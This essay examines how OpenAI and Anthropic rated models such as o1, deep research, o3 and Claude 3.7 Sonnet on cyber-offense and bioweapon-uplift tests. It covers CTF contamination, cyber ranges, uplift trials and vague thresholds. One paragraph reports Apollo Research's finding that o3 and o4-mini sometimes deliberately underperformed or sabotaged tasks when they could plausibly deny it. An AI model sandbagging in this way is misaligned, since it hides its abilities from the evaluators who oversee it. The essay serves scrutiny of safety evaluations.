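The o1 row has only one score, estimated from OpenAI's later remark that deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on collegiate challenges. The published tests were also a poor guide to o1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) why o1 often did worse than o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" had explained that the company ran its preparedness tests on an earlier version of o1, which was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz objected that the system card was meant to check whether o1 was safe to release but described a weaker model, and he thought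 readers could learn nothing about the released model from the cyber results. He would still have been surprised if o1 had belonged at High.

The American and British government institutes tested the full version of o1, which provides a partial check on OpenAI's rating. According to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, o1 performed about as well as the models it was compared with, except that it did somewhat better on cryptography challenges. The evidence for o1's Low rating is therefore thin, but the rating mattered little because OpenAI could also have released a model rated Medium.

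The GPT-4o row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and the test conditions were different. GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each of 172 challenges, with at most 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, while o3-mini had 12 attempts and 60 rounds. Two more attempts would hardly change a score of 1%, but the effect of the longer runs is harder to judge. OpenAI also repaired some challenges that had bugs or failed to start, fewer than 10% of the set, and warned that GPT-4o and o1 might have scored too low on the older version. The later rows are easier to compare. Without internet access, the highest score on professional challenges rose from 21% in January to 47% in February and 59% in April.

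Even these scores depend on how OpenAI counted successes. For deep research and later models, it ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but did not define the phrase. If a model solved a challenge in just one of its 16 runs, averaging over all possible sets of 12 runs would count the challenge as 75% solved, because three-quarters of those sets contain the success, while picking the best 12 runs would count it as fully solved. Picking the best runs would make a model look slightly more capable, so it would not have helped OpenAI stay below a threshold.

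OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* contains a larger discrepancy. It gives a CTF score of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025, less than half of o3's professional score. GPT-5, the newer model, is unlikely to have been that much worse, so OpenAI had probably changed the challenges or the number of attempts, and readers need to know both to interpret a CTF percentage.

The three levels describe what a human solver needs, and they are a weaker guide to difficulty for models. GPT-4o did marginally better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones, and o3-mini scored 21% on both. The high-school scores had little bearing on the verdicts. OpenAI said in January that it did not use them in any risk evaluation, and by the time of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) it had stopped reporting them because the challenges were too easy.

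OpenAI gave expert baselines for several of its biological tests but not for any level of its cybersecurity tests, so readers could not tell whether 59% was a typical score for a student, a professional, or neither.

OpenAI wrote that deep research met its "medium indicator threshold" without internet access, when it solved 55% of collegiate and 47% of professional CTF challenges. It had rated o3-mini Low when that model solved 21% of each. If the threshold was set in these percentages, it lay somewhere between the two models' scores. OpenAI defined Medium by how much more productive a model makes a skilled attacker, but no person took part in the CTF tests, and OpenAI did not explain how it got from such a score to that definition.

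Two days after rating deep research Medium, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model at the time but solved only 2% of the professional challenges, so size alone did not produce the higher scores. OpenAI credited the improvement in o3 and o4-mini to better use of tools and long runs. Real attackers need those skills too, so it is harder to dismiss the rising scores as measuring only the ability to solve puzzles.

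### When deep research looked up the answers

The highest scores in the table, for deep research with internet access, are also the least reliable. The challenges came from public competitions, and people had posted solutions to many of them. When OpenAI examined the model's runs, it found many in which the model had come across a crucial step, or the flag itself, in a posted solution to the same challenge. This contamination gives the model credit for a capability it hasn't shown.

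Some cases were hard to classify as contamination or not. The model might accidentally find part of a solution or a challenge's source code. It might also search for a solution and find only accounts of other challenges. OpenAI did not think this should count as contamination, since studying similar problems is a legitimate way to solve a new one.

When OpenAI excluded the runs in which the model had found hints or answers, the model's success rate for a single attempt fell from 62.9% to 59.1% on high-school challenges, from 56.8% to 39% on collegiate ones, and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones.

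The 17.7% cannot replace the 70% in the table, because the 70% allows 12 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI did not calculate a corrected score for 12 attempts because some challenges had fewer than 12 runs left. Readers cannot calculate it from the single-attempt rate either, because the challenges varied so much in difficulty. If the model had had the same 29.6% chance on every professional challenge, it would have solved about 98% of them within 12 attempts, far more than 70%.

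The 47% that deep research scored without internet access is the best substitute for the 70%. After OpenAI removed the contaminated runs, the single-attempt rates with and without access differed by less than the margin of error. Internet access therefore seems to have added little real hacking ability, and most of the gap between 47% and 70% probably came from the model finding hints and answers online.

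Removing runs can introduce its own errors, because a model that read a hint might have solved the challenge anyway, and the challenges with the most published solutions lose the most runs. Turning off the internet avoids both problems, and OpenAI had checked that every challenge was still solvable offline. The two methods gave similar results, which makes OpenAI's explanation fairly convincing. But a difference within the margin of error may still be real, especially on a small set of challenges.

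The correction is right for estimating how a model would do against a flaw that nobody has written about. But many real attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, and against these a published explanation helps an attacker as much as an original discovery would. For such attacks, 47% may understate what the model can achieve. It isn't clear that this adds much risk, though, because an attacker can also search for the explanation without a model.

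OpenAI wrote that deep research fell short of High even by its "most generous estimate", which included the contaminated runs, so scores of 91% on collegiate challenges and 70% on professional ones were not enough. This is the closest OpenAI came to publishing the CTF score that would indicate High, and it shows only that the score would have to be above these.

### The difference between a challenge and an attack

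OpenAI played down the concern that a score of 70% might raise, saying that CTFs are "not representative of how cyber operations are conducted". Someone attempting a CTF has one well-defined task and a hint about how to approach it, and knows there is a flaw to find. The route to the solution is direct, and mistakes have little or no consequence.

A real attacker may have to combine several flaws over a long sequence of steps while avoiding the victim's defences. Most of what the attacker finds is irrelevant, and the attacker has no assurance that the target has a usable weakness. OpenAI thought most individual capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges covered only a small part of one of these difficulties, and concluded that releasing deep research posed no significant risk to the general public.

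These differences make CTFs easier than a real operation, so when a model failed them, OpenAI could use the result to rule out the ability to carry out a real operation. GPT-4o's scores were a strong argument for rating it Low. Deep research solved about half of the professional challenges, so its scores could no longer rule out much. OpenAI needed a harder test and announced one in the same system card.

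The argument also fits the part of OpenAI's definition of High about whole operations better than the part about exploits. Combining steps and avoiding detection are central to an operation. Developing an exploit is more like playing a CTF, since the developer often works on a single program and has a private copy to practise on. But the developer gets no hint, doesn't know that a flaw exists, and usually faces software that is much larger and better protected than a competition exercise. Professional CTFs are therefore too easy to prove that a model can develop such exploits, but they resemble exploit development more than a complete attack.

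Although OpenAI rated deep research Medium, it wrote that the model's ability on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) was a meaningful advance that called for more evaluation, monitoring and safeguards. It was already tracking and disrupting high-priority attackers who used its products, a measure it had also listed for o3-mini. OpenAI noted that the same skills could help defenders find flaws and analyse malicious software, but said it did not count these benefits when it assessed the risk.

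### Two simulated networks

The harder test was a cyber range with two scenarios, which OpenAI introduced in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The larger scenario imitated a small online shop's network, with several connected machines and sensitive information in cloud storage. The model started with access to one machine and had to reach that information. The smaller scenario had only two machines, and the model had to move from one to the other and gain enough control to read protected data. OpenAI deliberately made the smaller scenario easier and admitted that its security weaknesses were not realistic.

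OpenAI built known weaknesses into both scenarios, and neither required the model to invent a new kind of attack. A capable model should have some success in exploiting these weaknesses one at a time. The difficulty lay in finding them and using them in the right order.

OpenAI tested each scenario in three conditions. In the first, the model received only its goal and a way into the starting machine. In the second, it also received a rough plan. In the third, it received "solver code" that did part of the work. OpenAI reported pass@12 for the first two conditions and the single-attempt success rate for the third.

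No model solved either scenario unaided or with hints. With solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both with what OpenAI described as reasonably high or high accuracy. Earlier models struggled with the online shop scenario even with the code, which they did not always read properly, though o1 and o3-mini could use it to solve the smaller scenario.

This is a clearer failure than anything in OpenAI's biological tests of o3. The scenarios were easier than attacking a well-defended company, and OpenAI's description mentions no defenders who might notice the intruder. A model that cannot break into a small, deliberately vulnerable network even with rough instructions is unlikely to manage a serious operation alone.

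The number of runs was small, however. OpenAI attempted the online shop 30 times in each condition. A model with a 9.5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 30 times in a row about once in 20 such tests, because

(1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05.

At 95% confidence, 30 failures in 30 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 9.5%. A model with that rate would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. For the smaller scenario, which OpenAI ran 16 times, the same calculation gives a limit of about 17% per attempt. The true rates were probably much lower. OpenAI also tested versions of o3 and o4-mini with internet access and versions trained not to refuse, and none solved the online shop scenario without solver code.

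OpenAI also recorded how far each model got. In the online shop, unaided models made little progress. With hints, o3 and o4-mini got much further, partly because the hints included which parts of the network mattered and in roughly what order. They then got stuck when they had to run their own code on the shop's web server, and the solver code got them past this step. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help and failed only at the final step. OpenAI cautioned that this was a rough measure of progress because it left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically.

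Until that month, OpenAI's definition of High had referred to a model carrying out an operation alone "provided with a detailed strategy". In these tests, o3 failed with a rough plan but succeeded with partial code. A detailed strategy would probably give more help than a rough plan and less than partial code, but OpenAI did not test one. Even success with a detailed strategy would not have put o3 at High, because the test networks were small and deliberately weak, while the definition concerned valuable, well-defended targets.

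The range provided much less evidence about exploit development. The weaknesses in the online shop were known types, and the smaller scenario was closer to a basic skills test. A model that explores networks poorly could still be good at finding a new flaw in one important program. OpenAI's main published evidence about the ability to find such flaws was still the CTF scores, and o3 had solved 59% of the professional challenges.

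All of these tests also measure a model's full ability only if the model is trying. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes underperformed on purpose, or sabotaged a task, when this served a goal they had been given and they could plausibly deny it. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in its tests of o3, but warned that a model's outputs would not necessarily reveal it. Neither finding concerned the cyber tests. More ordinary problems, such as losing track of a plan, seem enough to explain the failures there.

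### What an outside company found

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested the same models on its own challenges, which covered avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI published the results in its system card.

| Model | Easy (19) | Medium (13) | Hard (4) | Avoiding detection | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws |
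|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 51% | 29% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 14 | 9 | 0 | 51% | 25% | 34% |

o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 of the 36 challenges. o3 led by 18 percentage points on OpenAI's professional CTFs, but o4-mini solved more of the medium challenges here and was better at finding and exploiting flaws. The difference is small and could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about a model's exact CTF score, since a different set of challenges can rank the same two models differently.

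The hard challenges matter most for a High verdict, and neither model solved any of the four. A model that could solve half of all such challenges would fail four in a row one time in 16. The result shows that o3 was not reliably good at hard problems, but four challenges are too few to tell whether it could solve one occasionally.

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) also studied how the models approached the tasks, which helps to explain their scores. It wrote in its own account that the models sometimes built a copy of the target system from its source code to test ideas on, as a competent professional might. At other times they found key information for getting further access and then ignored it. OpenAI added in its summary that a model might mistake a minor setback for a serious failure and abandon its whole strategy.

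These weaknesses are to be expected if OpenAI's argument about CTFs is right. A model that misjudges its own progress can do well on a short challenge with a known goal but fail when it has to keep track of many steps. Pattern Labs' findings therefore independently support the result from the cyber range. According to OpenAI's summary, Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular itself wrote that the two models did not pose "a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool".

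The weaknesses may also be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. A person working with the model could notice that it had ignored a password or given up too soon, and tell it to go back. Pattern Labs partly accounted for this, since its conclusion was about help for a human attacker. OpenAI's main reasons for its verdict were about a model working alone.

OpenAI also let the American and British institutes test the two models' cyber abilities but, as with biology, left the institutes' findings out of the system card.

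### What "sufficiently succeed" meant

OpenAI decided that o3 and o4-mini were not High because neither model could "sufficiently succeed" in the professional CTFs or solve the range scenarios without solver code. Readers can check the second reason against the published results, but "sufficiently succeed" has no definite meaning because OpenAI did not publish a score that would count as sufficient.

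Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticized OpenAI for not explaining its biological verdicts, made the same objection to its cybersecurity verdicts. He pointed out that deep research had scored 70% on the professional CTFs, and said that OpenAI had not stated what score would indicate dangerous capabilities. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (July 2025), written after OpenAI had released a model that performed about as well as o3 on these tests, he doubted that OpenAI had got the best performance out of its models. He still found it very unclear what results would have concerned the company.

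His example was weaker than it looked because he described the 70% as deep research's score without internet access, when it was the contaminated score with access. Someone who knew only the 70% would have overestimated deep research and might have wondered why the more advanced o3 scored 59%.

OpenAI's system cards support a better reply than correcting one number. In February, the company had said that even the contaminated scores fell short of High, so readers knew that 70% was not enough, and o3 scored lower than that. It had also explained why success on CTFs could not establish that a model could carry out an attack, and had announced a more realistic test before releasing o3. On that test, o3 failed both scenarios in the conditions that mattered most. On this view, the verdict doesn't depend on the missing CTF number, though leaving it out is a flaw in the explanation.

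That is a good defence of the verdict on complete attacks, but a weaker defence of the claim about CTFs. If some CTF score would have indicated High, OpenAI could have published it. If CTFs are too unlike real attacks for any score to indicate High, then o3's failure to "sufficiently succeed" was not a reason to place it below High. OpenAI might have meant that a poor score shows a model is below High, but a good score doesn't show that it has reached High. That position is consistent, but OpenAI would need to say how low a score must be to count as poor, and 59% is not obviously low enough. The February minimum doesn't answer this, because OpenAI had since adopted a new version of its framework and did not say whether it had kept the old indicators.

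By the o3 card, the range results had in effect become the deciding evidence. In earlier cards, OpenAI stated after the CTF results which threshold the model had or had not met. In the o3 card, it reported the CTF scores without such a statement and drew its conclusion from the range results instead. Neither model had solved the scenarios without solver code, so OpenAI did not consider them a high risk for autonomous operations. OpenAI still cited the CTF scores in the summary as a supporting reason, although scores on the professional challenges had nearly tripled since January.

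Making the range the main test was reasonable, since it was closer to what the threshold described. But when OpenAI announced the range in February, it had already seen how well the early version of o3 behind deep research performed on CTFs, and it gave those results as part of its reason for wanting new tests. A careful developer would change a test that had become too easy, but a developer that wanted to avoid a High verdict might do the same, so the change alone is not evidence of either motive. OpenAI could have removed much of the doubt by stating beforehand what result on the range would count as High.

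OpenAI did not say what result on the cyber range, or on the CTFs, would make a model High. It wrote that it expected future models to do better on both range scenarios and that it had begun building harder ones. It left open whether a model that solved the online shop scenario unaided would be rated High or would only show that OpenAI needed another test.

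## How did Anthropic conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need stronger safeguards?

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, a day before OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create biological threats. The model could answer immediately or reason at length first in an "extended thinking" mode. Anthropic kept it under ASL-2, the weaker of its two sets of safeguards.

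In principle, Anthropic's conclusion was harder to justify than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic also published cut-off scores for most of its biological tests, so readers can check the conclusion against them.

### Six snapshots and a late release

Anthropic tested six saved versions of the model: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. Testing throughout training was new for the company and gave testers time to adapt their methods to extended thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, welcomed the change in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025). He reasoned that a model first tested when it is already very capable could hide what it can do.

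Some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking. For the internal Capability Report, Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved, while the public system card gave the final model's scores unless it said otherwise. Using the highest score is cautious, but it means that decision-makers may have seen more concerning scores than the public did.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote the report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. This process usually has one round, but the early results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed what Anthropic called "complex patterns", so the two teams went through several rounds before the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. The American and British government institutes also tested the model, and Anthropic sent them and METR a copy of the report for comment. The system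 card does not describe what the two teams disagreed about.

Bloomberg Businessweek gave a more dramatic account in May 2025. In mid-February, days before the planned release, senior members of the safety team told chief executive Dario Amodei that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. The red team was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and ran tests from a hotel room with outside experts from Gryphon Scientific. Staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei replied that they would not do a good job that way and told them to test more rigorously. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

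Anthropic was closing an investment round of several billion dollars at the time, and Amodei called the delay "painful". The episode is some evidence that the company would accept a painful delay to test a model properly, although the account relies heavily on Amodei. The episode also means that well-informed people inside Anthropic were seriously worried about the model shortly before the company declared it well below the threshold.

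### The uplift trials

The most direct evidence came from two uplift trials, one with Anthropic's employees and one with outside participants from the company Sepal AI. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte's graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

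| | Outside participants | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the internet only | 24% ± 9% | 27% ± 9% |
| Average score with the model as well | 50% ± 21% | 57% ± 20% |
| Ratio of the two averages | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Score needed for a ratio of 2.8 | 67% | 76% |
| Score needed for a ratio of 5 | 120% | 135% |

Anthropic judged these results by the average score with the model and by the ratio between the groups' scores. It had decided before the trials that an average of 80% with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. For the ratio, its threat analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement in a "real-world" trial would add significant risk, and that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic applied similar limits to the written trials.

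Anthropic said the result was acceptable because the ratio of 2.1 was below the 2.8 limit. The scores themselves, 50% and 57%, were less reassuring because they fell between the score that suggested several serious mistakes and the score that indicated ASL-3.

As the last row of the table shows, no model could produce a fivefold improvement on these baselines if scores stop at 100%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem about Anthropic's next system card, which used the same limits. They calculated that a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25% would require a score of 125%. They allowed that the scale might extend beyond 100%, but Anthropic had not published its range or the rubric. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticized OpenAI's verdicts, called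 that card's limits for the uplift trial "absurd".

The fivefold limit may have done little harm in practice, because average scores would have reached the 80% mark first. An average of 80% is only 3.3 times the outside participants' baseline and 3.0 times the staff's.

The 2.8 limit is more of a concern, since Anthropic relied on it. Whether a model exceeds this limit depends on how well people do without the model, which isn't true of the 80% mark. If the internet-only group had averaged 36%, the group using the model could have written perfect plans and still stayed within the limit, because 100 divided by 36 is less than 2.8. Recruiting more knowledgeable participants would therefore make any model look safer.

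A ratio of scores also differs from a ratio of risks. A real-world trial would naturally measure how often people succeed, and that rate could rise fivefold, for example from 1% to 5%. A rubric gives partial credit, so a score can rise by a much smaller factor than the chance of success. Suppose that a project has ten independent steps, all of which must work, and that a model raises the chance of getting each one right from 25% to 50%. The average score doubles, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.25^10 to 0.5^10, or from about one in a million to one in a thousand. The example is artificial, and one in a thousand is still a low chance.

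Anthropic defended using the real-world limits for a written trial as conservative, because a real attempt faces practical obstacles that a written plan does not. That argument is reasonable for obstacles outside the plan, but it doesn't address the arithmetic of partial credit.

The measurements were also imprecise. Anthropic gave neither the number of participants nor the meaning of the ± figures. In its later trial of Claude 4, according to the Future of Life Institute, the groups had 8 to 10 members. If the groups for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nine members each and the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard errors for the outside participants were about 7 points with the model and 3 points without it. The relative error of the ratio is then roughly

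√((7/50)² + (3/24)²) ≈ 0.19,

which gives a 95% range of about 1.4 to 3.0. Combining the two trials narrows the range to about 1.6 to 2.7, just within the limit. On these assumptions the result does support Anthropic's position, but only narrowly, and smaller groups would have left the question open.

Anthropic ran both trials on an earlier snapshot of the model, then checked that the final version scored in the same range on all the automated tests. This was a practical compromise, since repeating a two-day trial for every late change would be slow. But it assumes that two models with similar scores on automated tests are equally helpful to people, and the reason for running uplift trials is that automated tests measure this poorly.

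One Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, which was not a freak result if the ± figures are standard deviations. With an average of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten people would typically score close to 90%. The average also doesn't quite measure what matters for security, because an attack needs only one person or group to succeed. The employee may have been unusually good at using Claude, as staff at an AI company would be, but a determined attacker could learn that too. Without the model, staff scored only three points more than the outside participants.

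Anthropic replied that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world, and that nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without such mistakes. A plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless if one essential step is wrong, so this finding is better evidence about whether the model had reached the threshold than any average score.

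The strength of this evidence depends on whether the mistakes would have lasted. Participants had 12 hours and no opportunity to try anything out. The attacker in Anthropic's policy had up to a year, and might discover a mistake when a step failed and then ask the model about it. More time would also help people without the model, so it is unclear how the gap between the groups would change. Anthropic did not publish the number of critical failures in each group for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives those numbers for its Claude 4 models. That count would have shown whether the 91% plan needed one correction to work or several.

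### The other biological tests

Anthropic reported five other kinds of biological evidence. Only one of the four scored tests gave a result on the safe side of its threshold.

| Test | Result | Mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | 69.7% | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | Inconclusive |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | As good as experts, or better, on at least 27 of 33 | Below the mark |
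| Virology questions with images | Above the human baseline | Consistent expert level in every subfield | Not stated |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Slightly above the previous model | Human level or better on all four | Saturated, so no longer able to rule ASL-3 out |
| Expert red-teaming | Helpful at times, but with critical errors | No fixed mark; the experts' judgment | Below ASL-3, according to the experts |

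The long-form virology tasks came closest to showing a dangerous capability. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio and Deloitte to simulate the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The 13 subtasks covered both the design of the work and the laboratory protocols, and the model completed them as an agent, using tools over many steps. It scored about ten points below the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in and almost 20 points above the threshold for ruling it out. Anthropic used its most conservative scoring method, so other methods would presumably have produced a lower score. A score in this range called for further evaluation, but Anthropic did not specify which evaluation settled the question.

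Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored clearly below the mark only on the 33 questions about biological weapons, but that mark was very high. External experts graded the model's answers against those of PhDs in the relevant fields. A model exactly as good as the PhDs would beat them on about half the questions, or 16 or 17 of the 33. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them on 17, but the mark was 27, which a model could reach only if it were far better than the PhDs. Stein-Perlman also called this mark "absurd" when Anthropic used it again for its next models.

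A score of 17 out of 33 shows that the model was not superhuman at answering the questions, but not that it couldn't significantly help a beginner. As with OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, an adviser as good as a specialist could still teach a beginner a great deal. Anthropic could argue that it required a high score because knowledge alone does not make a weapon, but then a high score would have meant little. A low score would have been reassuring, but 17 is not low.

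Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored above the human baseline on the virology questions with images. Anthropic set a higher mark, expert performance in all virology specialities, because human virologists did well only in their own. It did not say whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached that mark. Ho and Berg rated this test most highly among the public ones and considered it much more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench, because its questions deal with practical laboratory problems and tacit knowledge.

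LAB-Bench includes the ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios questions that OpenAI used for o1-preview. Anthropic ran four parts of the benchmark without giving the model search or DNA-analysis software, and still concluded that it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Withdrawing a test that has stopped working is good practice, but it left Anthropic with less evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic used LAB-Bench again in its next system card.

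In the red-teaming, Deloitte's experts questioned the model for three days and judged whether releasing it without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found it more accurate and relevant than its predecessor in some cases, but it still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. Some experts thought it made too many of these errors to guide anyone through the whole process, while others emphasised notable improvements in parts of the process.

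Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on the critical failures in every plan from the uplift trials and the critical errors the model made when experts questioned it. The 2.1 ratio supported these findings. The automated tests contributed very little, as Anthropic more or less acknowledged when it wrote that the model was starting to meet or exceed human performance on a number of them.

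Both main findings depended on Deloitte, whose staff graded the plans and did the red-teaming. The company also helped design the long-form virology tasks and collect the expert scores for the virology questions. Deloitte had relevant expertise, and an outside grader is better than an internal one. But if its experts were wrong about which mistakes would be fatal, both findings would be wrong in the same direction. The American and British institutes could have provided a separate check. Anthropic said it had drawn on their analysis, but the system card does not include their results.

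Anthropic relied less than OpenAI on the claim that novices lack laboratory skills. It wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with knowledge, and that some experts thought the barrier was overstated. Anthropic later reported that in 2024 it had given eight people basic laboratory tasks, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without it, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many had assumed. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question, but it gave Anthropic a reason not to rely on the argument that OpenAI was using in January 2025.

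These tests were almost entirely about biology, although the threshold covered all CBRN weapons. Anthropic ran no specific tests on chemical weapons and based its view partly on work by the American and British institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tested the models under a formal partnership but shared only high-level results with the company. Anthropic also withheld some biological pass marks and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shared its complete assessment with its testing partners. The unpublished evidence might strengthen or weaken Anthropic's conclusion.

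### Cyber tests without a threshold

Anthropic's cyber tests were mostly challenges like capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. Many were developed with Pattern Labs, the company that later tested o3. Anthropic called a challenge easy if an expert would need less than three hours and medium if an expert would need three to five hours. The model had up to 30 attempts at each challenge, or five in the simulated networks.

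| Type of challenge | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Exploiting flaws in software on remote servers | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Analysing compiled programs | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Small networks | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Large simulated networks, with a special harness | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 13 of 23 | 4 of 13 |

The previous model had solved 11 easy challenges and 2 medium ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of the 34 competition challenges in a public set, and the previous model solved 14. Anthropic did not treat the results on this public set as important evidence.

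Anthropic did not run its hardest challenges because the model had not succeeded widely on the medium ones. Its rule was to run them if a model solved medium challenges in networks, software exploitation and at least one other category, or if experts judged that the model significantly increased what unsophisticated attackers could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved medium challenges in web applications and cryptography but none in small networks or software exploitation. Those last two categories had only two medium challenges each, so the decision rested largely on four failures. Skipping the hardest challenges saved effort on tests the model would probably have failed, but it left Anthropic without a direct measurement of the most dangerous skills.

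The model did best on the web challenges, solving seven of eight, but attacks of this kind worried Anthropic least. The company classed them with ransomware, as harmful but not catastrophic, and regarded attacks on whole networks as the main sign of catastrophic risk.

The network tests gave mixed results. The model failed all four small network challenges, in which it had to explore several machines and chain its own steps together. In two of three much larger simulations, each with 25 to 50 machines, it reached every objective and copied out all the target data. It did better in the simulations because of a harness called Incalmo, software that handled the low-level details of an attack so that the model could concentrate on what to do next. Anthropic said that the harness did not work outside these simulations and that the result did not indicate immediate harm, but called the result a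 "foreshadowing" of the role such models might soon play.

In OpenAI's tests two months later, o3 likewise solved the simulated networks only when it had code that did part of the work. Both models could follow or direct an attack but could not carry out every step by themselves. In Anthropic's tests, the obstacle was partly a lack of software that other people could write. A harness that worked on real networks would have removed much of the protection that the model's weaknesses provided, and a skilled group might need less effort to build one than to train a better model.

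Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would have automatically moved the model to ASL-3. The company described its hardest challenges as a way of ruling out ASL-4, whose safeguards it had not yet defined. For software exploitation, it wrote that a model would need to solve nearly all the easy and medium challenges before it could meaningfully assist in cyber operations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 of 13.

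That is a clear failure by the stated standard, though the standard is demanding. A model that solves fewer than half of such challenges might still save an attacker time on the ones it can solve. Anthropic had no ASL-3 threshold for cyber and was only reporting on progress in that area. Mowshowitz wrote that the cyber results were not close to ASL-3, which was a natural way to read a card organised around safety levels, but there was no such threshold to compare them with. For the same reason, readers can infer very little from the ASL-2 verdict about how dangerous the model was in cyber.

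### "Sufficiently far away"

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. In the same passage, it wrote that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

The first phrase came from the policy, which allowed Anthropic to release a model under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy had no category for a model just below a threshold, so the company had to either use this phrase or apply safeguards it had not finished building. The wording is therefore a less precise description of the evidence than it appears to be.

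The two statements are compatible, because a model can be well below a threshold while its successor, trained with much more computing power, exceeds it. The combination is still puzzling because the published biology results had barely changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as its predecessor in the uplift trial, on the virology questions and on the questions about biological weapons, and only slightly better on LAB-Bench. Readers might therefore have expected the next model to be comfortably below the threshold too.

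Anthropic may have known that its next model would be a bigger step, or seen more improvement in the results it withheld. A simpler explanation is that a model could require ASL-3 safeguards without reaching the threshold, because the policy applied them whenever Anthropic could not rule the capability out. By February 2025, Anthropic had few tests left that it could use to do so. If the next model helped someone write a plan without a fatal mistake, Anthropic would lose its strongest remaining argument that the model lacked the capability, even if other scores hardly changed. This would explain the warning, but it would also mean that the margin behind "sufficiently far away" was small.

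The margin mattered because the policy required Anthropic to allow for foreseeable improvements to the model, including any made by someone who had stolen it. Anthropic's section on biological tests does not estimate how much such improvements might add.

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability suggest that weak elicitation could have lowered its scores by a large amount. Stein-Perlman pointed out that on a set of research engineering tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its systems. But if even a modest part of the gap came from better elicitation, that part would be larger than the 0.03 difference between the two models. It is unknown whether the biological tests had a similar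 weakness, although Anthropic did try to elicit the model's full ability in them by using helpful-only versions, tools, repeated sampling and extended thinking where it could.

Most commentators accepted the verdict and paid more attention to the warning. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for a more serious effort than he had seen from other companies, and agreed that the model's plans were not reliable enough to work. Still, he described the uplift result as below the level for real problems "but not by all that much", and worried that participants had fewer supporting tools than attackers would soon have. He thought the biology results showed the model was getting close, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "sufficiently far away".

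Others noticed that the two companies' warnings had become similar. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, pointed out the "substantial probability" passage, and the policy analyst Dean Ball replied that he thought OpenAI's o3-mini card contained basically the same warning. Luca Righetti, who had found OpenAI's evidence for o1-preview inconclusive, noted that both companies were warning about their next models and investing in safeguards. He commended OpenAI for publishing its results consistently and Anthropic for sharing much more than before.

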